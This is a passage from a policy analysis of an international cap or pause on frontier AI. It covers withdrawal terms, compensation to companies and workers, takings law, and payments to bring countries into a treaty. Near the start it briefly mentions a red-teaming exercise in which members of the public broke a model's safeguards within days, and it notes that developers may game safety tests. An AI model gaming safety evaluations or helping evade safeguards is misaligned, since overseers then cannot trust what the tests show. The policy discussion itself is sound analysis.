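| One country withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Whoever can restart fastest |

Progress in safety research is the best guide to when a limit should be lifted, but it is the hardest to measure. In one experiment that Finke cites, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers let anyone try, several people succeeded within five days. Conditions for lifting a limit can also be manipulated. A company that wants the limit gone will try to pass the test rather than improve safety, and someone who wants to keep the limit could stage an AI incident.

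Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the signatories couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. Any of them could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the leaders and starts building. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the signatories would have just enough warning to stay ahead. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Such clauses have a mixed record. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the non-proliferation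 treaty.

A right to withdraw is also more useful to countries with many chips. The United States could be training much larger models four months after giving notice, while a signatory with few chips could do little with the same right.

Ending the limit on a fixed date has the same bias, because developers keep accumulating chips in the meantime. Suppose the leader and the rival in the earlier example, with 80 and 18 units, double their stocks every year. After five years they would hold 2,560 and 576. If the limit then ended all at once, the leader could attempt a run 32 times larger than any it could have managed before the limit, and the gap between the two would reopen immediately. This sudden change might be more dangerous than anything the limit had prevented.

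Finke envisages raising the ceiling gradually, which would help with both problems. If each step stayed within the rival's reach, the leader's larger stock of chips would give it little advantage in any single training run, and researchers could study each generation of models before the next. But the steps would have to be small enough for the countries that are behind to keep up, and the leader would be paying for chips it couldn't fully use.

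The other option is to let a joint international project pass the ceiling first, while it still applies to everyone else. Scher and colleagues make such a project one of their conditions for ending the halt. It would remove the race between companies and give countries that are behind a share in frontier AI without their having to build it themselves. But governments would have to agree on who runs the project, who pays and who may use its models, and it might become more powerful than any of its members. Finke also notes that if the treaty required a particular country to take part before the limit could end, that country could keep the limit in place by refusing to join.

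## Are companies, investors and workers owed compensation?

A cap or a pause would stop some companies from doing lawful work in which they have invested heavily, and they would probably ask governments to cover the loss. Whether they should get anything depends partly on what the money is for. Suppose a government halts a training run on which a company has already spent $1 billion. It could pay out for any of four reasons:

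| Payment | Reason for paying | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The company had a fair claim not to suffer the loss | The loss |
| Side payment | The company could otherwise block the rule | Whatever wins its agreement |
| Insurance | The company paid premiums against this event | What the policy covers |
| Adjustment help | People need money to move to other work | The cost of moving |

*In Defense of Compensation* (Kaplan 2018) treats compensation as a way to right a wrong, as far as money can, when the harm itself can't be undone. On that view, a loss alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation. A café that loses half its customers to a better one across the street isn't owed any, because nobody has wronged it.

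Governments should compensate a company with a good claim even if it is too weak to obstruct a slowdown. They may also make a side payment to a company that merely has good lobbyists, but that company has no grounds for complaint if they find a less expensive way to overcome its opposition.

### The case for paying

AI companies bought chips and signed long electricity contracts when no rules limited how fast they could develop AI, and President Trump encouraged them. Changing the rules after the money is spent looks like a breach of faith. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted a similar argument in 2016. The German government had extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors in late 2010, then reversed its decision after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. The court upheld the closures but ruled that operators were owed some compensation for investments they had made in those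 few months because they trusted the extension.

There is also an economic argument for stable rules. Shavell (2008) points out that changing a rule brings smaller net benefits once people have paid to comply with the old one. For AI, this is mostly a reason to apply new limits to future data centres and training runs instead of existing ones, and it doesn't show that anyone should get cash compensation.

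It also seems fairer to spread the cost. If a slowdown makes eight billion people safer, it is odd for the shareholders of a dozen companies alone to pay for it.

Finally, compensation softens opposition. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the money behind the AI companies "bets on speed" and keeps them from slowing down. If that is right, a limit may need investors' consent, and paying them might be the quickest way to get it. But this argument would apply equally to investors who deserved nothing, so it doesn't show that investors are owed compensation.

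### The case against

People can be owed compensation only for losing something they had a right to. A company has no right to expose strangers to a serious danger they haven't accepted, as a factory does when it dumps solvent in a river. If frontier training does this, stopping it takes away nothing the company had a right to. This holds even if the training was legal, because the law often permits dangerous things until legislators understand them, as it did with asbestos for decades. When Quebec's last asbestos mines shut, Canada's government promised up to C$50 million to help the mining region find other work, rather than to pay for the lost asbestos.

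The argument against compensation is weakest in assuming that the model is dangerous. A company has a stronger complaint if the model it was stopped from training would have been harmless. But the government has to decide before anyone knows whether a model is harmless, and a developer that can't show its model is safe has little ground to object when others assume it might not be. The argument also doesn't apply to suppliers such as electrical contractors, who endanger nobody. Their claims are weak for a different reason, which is that no supplier has a right to its customers' future orders.

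Another objection to compensating investors is that the price they paid already allowed for the risk. Suppose a share would be worth $100 without a slowdown and $70 with one, and buyers think there is a 30% chance of a slowdown. They will pay about $91. If the slowdown comes, they lose $21, but they got a $9 discount for taking that chance. A government that paid them the full $30 difference would leave them better off than before the slowdown. If buyers expected the government to restore whatever the price had been the day before, they would pay $100 from the start, as though no slowdown were possible.

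Anyone who has invested in a frontier company since September did so after its head, or the heads of its rivals, had publicly called for a slowdown. *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026) quotes Altman calling this an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety". People who invested in 2021 had less warning, but most of them have made so much money since that a slowdown would only reduce their profit.

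### Why expecting payment encourages racing

The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow made the best-known argument against compensating people for changes in the law. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he treats a possible new law as a business risk like any other. Markets usually decide how much of a risk people should carry and how much they should insure, and he thinks they do this better than government relief does.

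Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, illustrates the point with floods. If the government pays for every flooded building, people will put too many buildings next to rivers, because they keep the gains in dry years and taxpayers cover the losses in wet ones. Economists call this moral hazard. Compensating companies for bans on products that might prove harmful creates the same problem. A company that expects to bear the loss from a ban will invest less in a product the likelier it is to be harmful, which is what everyone else should want.

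A hypothetical $10 billion training run will earn $16 billion if governments leave it alone and nothing if they stop it. The company thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

- **Without compensation**, the run is worth $8 billion on average and costs $10 billion, so the company doesn't start it.
- **With a refund of its costs**, the company gets either $16 billion or its $10 billion back. The average is $13 billion, so it starts.

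If the government promises to compensate companies for stopping dangerous projects, a company may start one that it otherwise wouldn't have, and the government must then pay to end it. Compensation based on lost profits would be worse, since the companies with the most aggressive plans would collect the most.

Kaplow also thinks the appeal to reliance is circular. Companies can reasonably expect payment only if governments normally pay, so the expectation can't settle whether governments should. He adds that gains and losses should be treated similarly. Shareholders gained when Washington declined to limit the speed of AI development, and nobody proposed to tax that gain away, so it is hard to see why taxpayers should cover the loss if Washington later imposes a limit.

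He goes further for products that were already dangerous before the regulator found out, suggesting that the most efficient rule may be to charge the maker for past harm too. An AI developer might then owe money for risks it has already imposed.

Kaplow acknowledges that his main argument assumes the new rule is a good one. But governments can abuse their power by singling out a company they dislike or seizing property because it is convenient, and a duty to pay compensation might discourage that. His argument also applies better to large companies and diversified investors than to individuals, including workers, who may misjudge a risk and have trouble insuring against it.

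### Would the companies lose anything?

Compensation is owed only for a loss, and a slowdown could leave AI laboratories better off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy them all. He assumes that racing through the most dangerous stage takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule common to all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, lengthens this stage to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. When these results are put into his formula for the joint payoff, the slower path is worth more than three times as much to the laboratories as racing. A rule that adds at most 12 months would still roughly double their joint payoff.

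The gain is that large because the model assumes racing carries a 75% risk, which is far above most forecasts. At a 25% risk, no rule could raise the joint payoff by more than a third, and at a very low risk the payoff would hardly rise. The model also leaves out the costs to customers during the wait.

Some of the savings don't depend on averting a catastrophe. In the scenario with 12 extra months, the laboratories cut research from 50% of their compute to under 8%, which leaves nearly twice as much compute for paying customers, if enough customers want it. Companies in other industries have welcomed joint limits for similar reasons. In 1969 American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on television together, which none of them could afford to do alone. After the ban took effect in 1971, their advertising spending dropped sharply.

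A limit can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Kaplow notes that banning only new manufacturers from making a product may leave existing ones better off, because no new competitors can enter. A rule that let today's leaders keep their frontier models but barred others from building equally capable ones would protect those leaders in the same way, and it would be strange to compensate them for it.

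By contrast, a company that has to stop alone can lose ground to its rivals. In Gan's model, when a laboratory falls a year behind two evenly matched rivals, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 17%. Chip makers and cloud companies would probably lose under any strict limit, since they earn money from the race itself. But a loss alone doesn't entitle them to compensation.

### What US law would require

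The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. It is harder to decide whether owners are owed compensation when the government limits what they may do with their property but takes none of it for itself.

The leading U.S. case on when regulation requires compensation is the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Penn Central Transp. Co. v. New York City*. The city had declared Grand Central Terminal a landmark and refused to let its owner build a 55-storey tower on top, for which a developer had promised at least $3 million a year. The Court ruled against the owner. It said it had no fixed formula and would weigh the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule upset the expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. It also said judges must consider the whole property, so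 the owner couldn't treat the air above the station as a separate property that the city had taken entirely.

The Court also listed earlier owners who had received no compensation. Kansas had outlawed the liquor business, the federal government had closed gold mines to free skilled miners for other work, and Los Angeles had shut a brickyard whose land lost 87.5% of its value. In the private investor's scenario for a two-year pause, frontier AI laboratories lose 69% of their value, a smaller share than the brickyard's land lost.

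A slowdown would be temporary, so the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) is relevant. Construction was making Lake Tahoe cloudy, so the planning agency banned building on the most sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Some 400 owners of empty lots argued that even a temporary ban on all use always required payment. The Court disagreed. It said that land regains its value when a ban ends, and that having to pay might make officials rush their planning or give up such bans, which would lead owners to hurry to build before a plan was in place. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the owners had really waited almost six years, counting a later court order, and that the government would have had to pay if it had leased the land for that time.

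These cases suggest that a general waiting period, cap or one-year pause on frontier AI would probably not require compensation. Companies could keep selling existing models, the rule would cover everyone, and several of their chief executives had asked for something like it. The answer is less certain for a long pause. The Court said that a ban lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". A finished model, unlike a lot by a lake, would also be nearly worthless if its owner could not release it for 32 months.

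The government would have to pay if it took something for itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (June 2026) argues that Senator Sanders's proposal to seize half of the big AI companies' stock would be an obvious taking, even if Congress called it a tax. By contrast, the post accepts restrictions on dangerous uses of AI. By the same reasoning, a government that seized a company's chips or models for a joint international project would owe the company their value.

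Transparency rules might cause more legal trouble than limits on the speed of development. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, and that AI companies depend on trade secrets because copyright and patents give them little protection. The AI company xAI has sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. A judge refused in March to block the law because the summary seemed to reveal no secrets, and xAI appealed. Rules that let outside evaluators inspect a company's information and keep it confidential should be legally safer than rules requiring publication. Musser suggests letting companies claim payment through arbitration, so that one successful claim doesn't invalidate the whole law.

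**Foreign investors** may have another route. Many trade and investment treaties let them bring claims against a government in an international tribunal instead of its own courts. After Germany's nuclear reversal, the Swedish company Vattenfall claimed about €4.7 billion. In 2021 Germany settled that case and the operators' domestic claims for about €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.4 billion. Governments have had more success defending general safety rules. In 2005 a tribunal rejected the Canadian company Methanex's claim over California's ban on a petrol additive, because the ban served a public purpose, didn't discriminate and broke no specific promise. In 2016 another tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim over Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules. Governments that want the freedom to slow AI later should therefore avoid promising investors that they won't.

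### Three buyouts

Governments have sometimes paid when they ended a business, whether or not a court would have made them.

| | Sum | Who paid | Who received it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in most British colonies, 1833 | £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending | Taxpayers, who finished repaying the debt in 2015 | Slave owners | Slavery ended, but forced "apprenticeship" lasted until 1838 |
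| US tobacco quotas, 2004 | About $10 billion over ten years | Tobacco companies | Owners of quotas and growers | Farms growing tobacco fell from 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007; output soon recovered most of its initial fall |
| German lignite, 2020 | Up to €4.35 billion for two companies and €40 billion for coal regions | Taxpayers | RWE, LEAG and regional projects | Lignite plants to close by 2038 at the latest, many by 2030 |

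Britain's payment to slave owners when it abolished slavery was a side payment, though the owners called it compensation. The government first offered them a £15 million loan, then changed this to a £20 million gift after they objected. Parliament contained many slave owners and their allies, so the money probably helped to pass the law. The roughly 800,000 people freed were the ones with a claim to compensation, and they got nothing. AI companies have done nothing comparable to slavery, but the case shows that when political power determines the size of a payment, all of it can go to the wrong side. Calling the payment compensation made matters worse by implying that the owners had been entitled to what they lost.

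**The tobacco buyout** ended a system from the 1930s under which farmers could sell tobacco only if they held a quota. Quotas had become valuable, and many owners rented theirs out instead of farming. The government paid owners $7 and growers $3 per pound of 2002 quota, so nobody could raise the payment by planting more after the law passed. Using a past date removes much of Kaplow's problem. But the government was buying back a privilege, and farmers could still grow tobacco after the buyout. If governments give today's AI companies free compute allowances under a cap, the companies will come to see them as property, and a later government may have to buy them back.

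Germany's compensation for closing lignite plants shows how hard it is to calculate lost profit. The European Commission opened an inquiry in 2021 because it doubted the assumptions about how long the plants would have stayed profitable as carbon prices rose, and it did not approve RWE's €2.6 billion until the end of 2023. By then RWE had agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030, eight years early, without further compensation, which suggests that the last years were not worth much to it. A frontier AI company's lost profit would be far harder to estimate, because it would come from products nobody has sold yet.

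The coal regions are due to receive about nine times as much as the companies. Only about 20,000 people worked in lignite mining and its power stations, so the regional money is about €2 million per job. It pays for railways, research institutes and new industry, including a train maintenance works in Cottbus with room for about 1,200 staff. Part of a separate fund of up to €5 billion supports older workers until they can draw a pension. Spending on that scale can sustain a region's economy, but it would be wasteful for data-centre construction, where most workers move on within a year or two anyway.

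### A just transition for which workers?

Workers' claims are usually made under the name "just transition". The idea came from American trade unionists, above all Tony Mazzocchi of the oil and chemical workers' union, who thought people who lost their jobs to environmental rules should get income and education while they started again. The argument is that workers who made an honest living in an industry society wanted shouldn't bear the cost of closing it. The preamble to the 2015 Paris Agreement mentions just transition.

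Workers have a better case for help than shareholders. Investors can spread their risk across many companies, but an electrician who builds data centres has one job and can't buy insurance against the end of the boom. She also has less influence over how dangerous the next model is. Generous support might create moral hazard by drawing more people into a trade that won't last, but few people choose a career based on the help they would get if a government closed it. A frontier researcher with valuable shares in her company is in a position closer to an investor's.

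Compensation, as usually understood, covers people harmed by slower AI, because they would lose their work through a government decision. It less clearly covers people harmed by faster AI, such as a graduate whom no software company will hire, because no government has ordered firms to replace her. But it makes little difference to someone out of work whether a law or a machine was responsible, and Kaplow's comparison of government risk with market risk also supports treating the two groups alike. A government that allows fast AI development has also made a decision, which benefits most people and harms a few.

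A fund only for people harmed by a slowdown would help an electrician who loses a well-paid job on a building site, but not a graduate whose prospects may be worse. It would also pay some workers to accept a policy that protects other workers. Since a slowdown might give the graduate more time to adapt, counting only the jobs it ends would overstate the harm to workers as a whole.

Help that depends on the cause of a job loss is also hard to run. The US programme for workers displaced by imports required them to show that trade was responsible, and proving that AI was responsible would be harder. Economists with payroll records for millions of people can't yet say how much of the fall in young people's employment AI caused, so a single applicant would have little chance of proving that it caused their job loss. People who were never hired would have no job loss to attribute to AI.

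It seems better to give the same help to anyone who loses work or can't find it, whatever the reason. One model is wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If the electrician's pay falls from $110,000 a year to $80,000, a scheme that covers half the gap for two years would pay her $30,000. The United States has tried a small version for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to imports, paying at most $10,000 each. New graduates have no old wage to insure, so governments would need to help them in other ways, such as paid training or a subsidy for employers who hire them.

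National schemes would still miss many of the people affected. A technician in a South Korean chip factory could lose his job because the United States and China agreed to slow down, and neither country's labour laws would normally entitle him to compensation. He would have to claim through his own government, which could pay him or ask for help as part of the agreement.

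## Paying countries to take part

A government can order its own companies to slow down, but it can't order another country to sign a treaty. A country that expects to lose from an agreement will stay out unless the others make it worth joining. They can do this by transferring money or anything else the country values, such as chips, access to models or lower tariffs. The transfer only has to be enough to change that government's decision, unlike the compensation a government might owe its own companies and workers.

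### When a country gains by joining

A government that considers only its own country's interest will join if

**G − C + T ≥ O**

Here *G* is what the country gains from lower risk, *C* is what restraint costs it, and *T* is the transfer it receives, which is negative if it pays. *O* is what it would get by staying outside the agreement. If the agreement would collapse without this country, *O* is the value to it of an unrestrained race. If the others would go ahead anyway, *O* is higher, because the country would still get most of the safety their restraint produced.

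Suppose three countries negotiate a slowdown. One leads in frontier AI, another follows close behind, and the third, an adopter, trains no frontier models but uses other countries' models. The figures below are invented and show billions of dollars a year relative to an unrestrained race.

| | Gain from lower risk | Cost of slowing | Result without a transfer | Transfer | Result with the transfer |
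|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 200 | 160 | +40 | −20 | +20 |
| Follower | 100 | 170 | −70 | +80 | +10 |
| Adopter | 120 | 20 | +100 | −60 | +40 |

The follower bears the highest cost because it gives up its chance of catching up. Without a transfer, it refuses to take part and all three countries keep racing, forgoing a joint gain of $70 billion. With the transfer, all three gain. The follower would accept anything above $70 billion and the other two could afford up to $140 billion, so the size of the transfer depends on how well each side bargains.

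### How free riding can undo the deal

The adopter has a reason to pay, because the leader's whole gain of $40 billion wouldn't cover the $70 billion the follower needs. Suppose there are instead ten smaller adopters, each gaining $10 billion and paying $6 billion. If one refuses to pay, the follower still receives $74 billion and signs. The country that refused keeps $10 billion instead of $4 billion, and the other nine can see that. If six refuse, the remaining four contribute $24 billion, and the follower would be $6 billion short even if the leader gave up its entire gain. Unless the four pay more, the deal collapses, and the countries that refused lose their protection too.

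The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource and no outside authority can enforce the agreement. The UN's food agency, FAO, has published a version of his model with ten identical countries, each deciding how much pollution to cut. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider cuts only as much as is best for itself.

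| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The agreement stops growing at three members because a fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The world ends up with less than a third of what full cooperation would bring. Full cooperation wouldn't last, because the first country to leave would raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600.

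Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, later found that three countries are too many to cooperate fully on some problems, while 200 can do so on others. In FAO's version, two countries on their own would both sign, which is encouraging for frontier AI.

Free riding also works differently for AI. A country that cheats on a carbon treaty still benefits from other countries' emissions cuts, but one that races towards a dangerous AI system while others pause may destroy their safety and its own. Countries that do no frontier work can free ride more easily, by letting others pay the follower. It would therefore probably be harder for a slowdown fund to collect money from these countries than for the two main powers to see why both must stop.

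### Leverage and fair claims

In the example, the adopters, which never trained a frontier model, pay $60 billion to the follower, which wants to train one. Under the contribution principle, the follower would bear its own losses instead. Under the ability-to-pay principle, poor adopters would receive money. But a negotiator who only wants signatures has no reason to offer anything to a poor country with no frontier chips, because that country has nothing to withhold.

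If governments pay the follower to stop, another country with enough engineers and money might start a frontier programme so that it can be paid to stop too. Paying only for work that existed before the negotiations began would reduce this incentive. The American tobacco buyout reduced a similar incentive by basing payments on past quotas.

An agreement could have two funds, one to pay the country trailing in AI development for its consent and one to help poor countries with the cost of waiting for AI's benefits. The fund for poor countries would be cut first when budgets tightened, because its recipients couldn't make the agreement collapse. A treaty could protect that fund by fixing each rich country's contribution in advance, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone does.

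### Can two rivals keep a pause going?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies the condition for joining to a leader and a follower that distrust each other. Under the agreement, both stop making their models more capable, continue safety research and pay for inspections. The follower starts six months behind. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it gets about 81% of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes.

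Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for strategic control of the world. The two countries split the 4 equally unless one gets ahead alone. He multiplies these values by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and subtracts the cost of developing or waiting.

| What the two countries do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 each |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 each |
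| One races unanswered | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 for the racer |
| | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the country that waits |

Each country prefers a joint pause to a joint race, but likes racing alone best. Gan chose these values for illustration and says no evidence supports any particular values.

A pause can hold only if cheating leaves a country no better off than complying, and if inspections cost each country no more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. A 32% chance of finding a secret programme in time to respond is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater then expects 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Inspectors would still miss most cheaters, so a government that cared more about safety than average payoffs would want many more inspections.

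A pause gets harder to enforce over time because countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors then have less time to find a secret programme and must look more often, which costs more. In Gan's main example, inspections cost more than the countries are willing to pay once the pause has lasted 18.9 months. The pause can last 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, but it can't begin if they cost twice as much.

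Gan's model doesn't include payments between countries, but his formulas can be used to estimate their effect. If the leader could expect 55% of strategic control in an open race, the follower gains less by cooperating, and the pause can last only 10.8 months. Paying the follower at the start, with about 4% of the leader's gain from cooperation, would extend that limit to about 12 months. Paying the same sum only after the follower has kept its promise would extend it to about 15 months, because a follower that cheated would forfeit the money.

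Whether a pause holds also depends heavily on the payoffs. In the example above, the risk of catastrophe is 40% in a race and 10% in a joint pause. In Gan's simulation of AI development, a race carries an 80% risk, and a 36-month joint pause cuts it to 2.3%. With those figures, a pause holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that a country that discovers cheating would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. When Gan lowers the assumed risk of full-speed development from 75% to 25%, cooperation is worth less, and at the same inspection cost the pause lasts about three days.

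He also assumes that the first country to finish the dangerous stage somehow ends the danger from the other country. Without that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79% instead of 7%. His exact dates deserve little trust, but the mechanism seems sound. Over time, an agreement that lets chips pile up needs cheaper inspections, faster responses or limits on new chips.

### Penalties instead of payments

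Countries can also make staying out worse, which lowers *O* in the condition for joining. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from countries that don't join. Members collect the tariff revenue, so enforcing the penalty doesn't hurt them the way many sanctions do.

Nordhaus tested the idea with a model of 15 regions. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 2% tariff brought every region in. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, few regions joined even when tariffs were high, because cutting emissions costs more at a higher carbon price while the penalty stays the same. Without tariffs, every coalition broke up, including one made up of the countries with binding Kyoto targets.

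Nordhaus left out transfers between members because he thought they would make a coalition unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the division, two of them can vote for 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of the others 120, and the bargaining never settles. A fixed formula for contributions avoids this, as does requiring everyone to agree to changes. Nordhaus would exempt poor countries until they reached middle income.

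For AI, a club could deny outsiders chips and the best models. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but it hasn't offered to lift the restrictions in exchange for a slowdown, so they put China at a disadvantage without giving it a reason to join.

Ordinary tariffs are probably too weak to get a superpower to take part. In Nordhaus's model, a 2% tariff by every other region costs the United States about $10 billion a year. A strict one-year AI slowdown could cost it up to $770 billion. Nordhaus also assumes that trade law would forbid retaliation, but in 2025 China responded to American trade measures by restricting exports of rare earths, which chip and magnet makers need.

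Penalties seem more useful against smaller countries, such as one that offered to host banned training runs in its data centres. They need no fund, and they cost nothing if the threat works. But they would fall hardest on poor countries that did not create the danger and depend on club members for their AI. Nordhaus warned that his plan could damage the world trading system, and a club that cut off AI services could similarly damage trust in those services.

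### Four attempts to pay

Governments have tried several ways of paying for environmental restraint. In two of the cases below, the payments were meant to directly change how a country uses its own resources. The 2024 goal is a broader promise of money.

| | Who was to pay | How they set the sum | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, from 1991 | Richer members | Extra cost of obeying the treaty, divided by the UN's scale | $3.9 billion paid out by 2025; developing countries gave up CFCs |
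| Yasuní offer, Ecuador, 2007 | Anyone willing | Half of the expected oil revenue, $3.6 billion | About $13 million arrived; drilling began in 2016 |
| South Africa's energy partnership, 2021 | Britain, France, Germany, the United States and the EU, later joined by others | Negotiated pledge of $8.5 billion | Mostly loans; the United States left in 2025; coal plants closed late |
| UN climate finance goal, 2024 | Developed countries, which "take the lead" | Negotiated total of $300 billion a year by 2035, without national shares | Several donors are cutting their budgets |

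The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited ozone-destroying chemicals such as the CFCs in refrigerators, is the strongest case for paying countries to take part. *Article 5*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of these chemicals a head delay compliance by ten years. China and India still stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries comply. Both had a fair claim to payment, having caused little of the damage, and their growing use of CFCs gave them leverage because it could have cancelled everyone else's cuts. In AI, the countries with the most leverage are mostly not the ones with the best claims.

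Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the Fund must cover "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $2 million on new equipment anyway, and equipment without CFCs costs $2.6 million, the extra cost is $600,000. The members agree on a list of costs that count, and they have had to keep refining it. For example, according to the Ozone Secretariat, they had to decide whether factories that had already converted once could claim for a second conversion.

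The richer members divide the bill using the scale that sets UN membership fees, which depends mainly on national income. For 2024 to 2026 the United States owes 22%, Japan 13.6% and Germany 10.4%, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. Donors and recipients have balanced representation on the committee that runs the Fund. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group. If a poor country notifies the other members that it can't comply because help hasn't arrived, they must meet to consider the problem before they can start proceedings against it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's text of the treaty.

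CSRwire reports that developed countries stopped nearly all use of CFCs by 1996 and that developing countries had until 2010. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has supported 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, an environmental institute, attributes much of the treaty's success to the Fund. But the payments alone don't explain why nearly every country joined, because the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and substitutes for CFCs turned out to be cheap.

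Members have since extended the treaty to HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Almost all have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). But money is becoming scarcer. Experts estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that members approved $695 million in November. Unspent money from earlier rounds may fill part of the gap, as it did for 2024 to 2026.

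An AI agreement could copy the rule on extra costs for expenses that countries can document, such as tracking chips, securing data centres and hosting inspectors. It couldn't use the rule for forgone growth, because countries can't document the income they would have earned from companies that were never started.

**Ecuador's Yasuní offer** resembles a paid AI pause more closely, because it asked the world to pay a country not to do something. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under a rainforest national park if other countries gave Ecuador half of what it would have earned from the oil. No government was obliged to contribute, and each could hope that others would. Donors also worried that other oil countries would make similar demands and that a later Ecuadorian government might drill anyway. Correa cancelled the offer in 2013 after Ecuador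 had received less than 0.4% of the money it had asked for. Ecuadorians voted in 2023 to stop the drilling, without any payment from abroad, but the government has been slow to close the wells.

A country that accepted money to stop frontier training could also change its mind, and it would still have its chips and engineers. Regular payments that stopped if it resumed training would give it a reason to keep its promise. Paying Ecuador to leave its oil in the ground would have meant buying a promise that might have to last for centuries, while an AI pause might need to last only until safety research caught up.

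**South Africa's partnership** was supposed to help the country, which gets most of its electricity from coal, close coal plants early and support their workers. Only about 4% of the original $8.5 billion was grants. The rest was mostly loans, some at commercial rates. The government estimated that the transition would cost nearly $100 billion over five years. Severe power cuts also made closing working plants unpopular, and the government postponed several closures. The Trump administration withdrew the United States from the partnership in 2025, removing about $1 billion in possible investment. Loans can help a country pay for projects that earn money, but they are a poor way to pay for restraint because it brings in no income to repay them.

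Before the 2024 climate finance goal was agreed, poor countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year. The final text left that as an aim for all sources of money together and asked developed countries to lead only on $300 billion. Private investment counts towards the smaller figure, and no country has a fixed share, so a donor can cut its budget without breaking a specific promise. Germany set itself a target of €6 billion a year and missed it last year (Eckstein 2026, *Multilateral climate funds*). Contributions to the ozone fund are much smaller, but each government can see exactly what it owes.

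### What AI proposals offer

Some proposals for AI would offer countries a share of the gains instead of a payment for their losses. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three kinds of sharing. Countries with frontier AI could share the means of building it (such as compute, data and training), access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns. Most supporters of benefit sharing want to reduce poverty or make countries less dependent on foreign technology. The report also considers making access conditional on accepting safety rules, as a way to win support for them.

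The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe has proposed "Chips for Peace", under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that joined them, and keep dangerous models and the means of building them from countries that didn't. He borrowed the idea from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for helping other countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The offer would suit a country that wanted cheap AI and had no plans to build its own. It would be much less attractive to China, which has its own models and wouldn't want to depend on an American-led group.

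*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from an Oxford research group, combines the redistribution of economic gains, help with technology and skills, and measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, experts at a related workshop proposed public AI infrastructure modelled on India's digital payment system, which banks and apps share. Such infrastructure could help people in poor countries even during a pause in frontier development, because it would rely on existing models.

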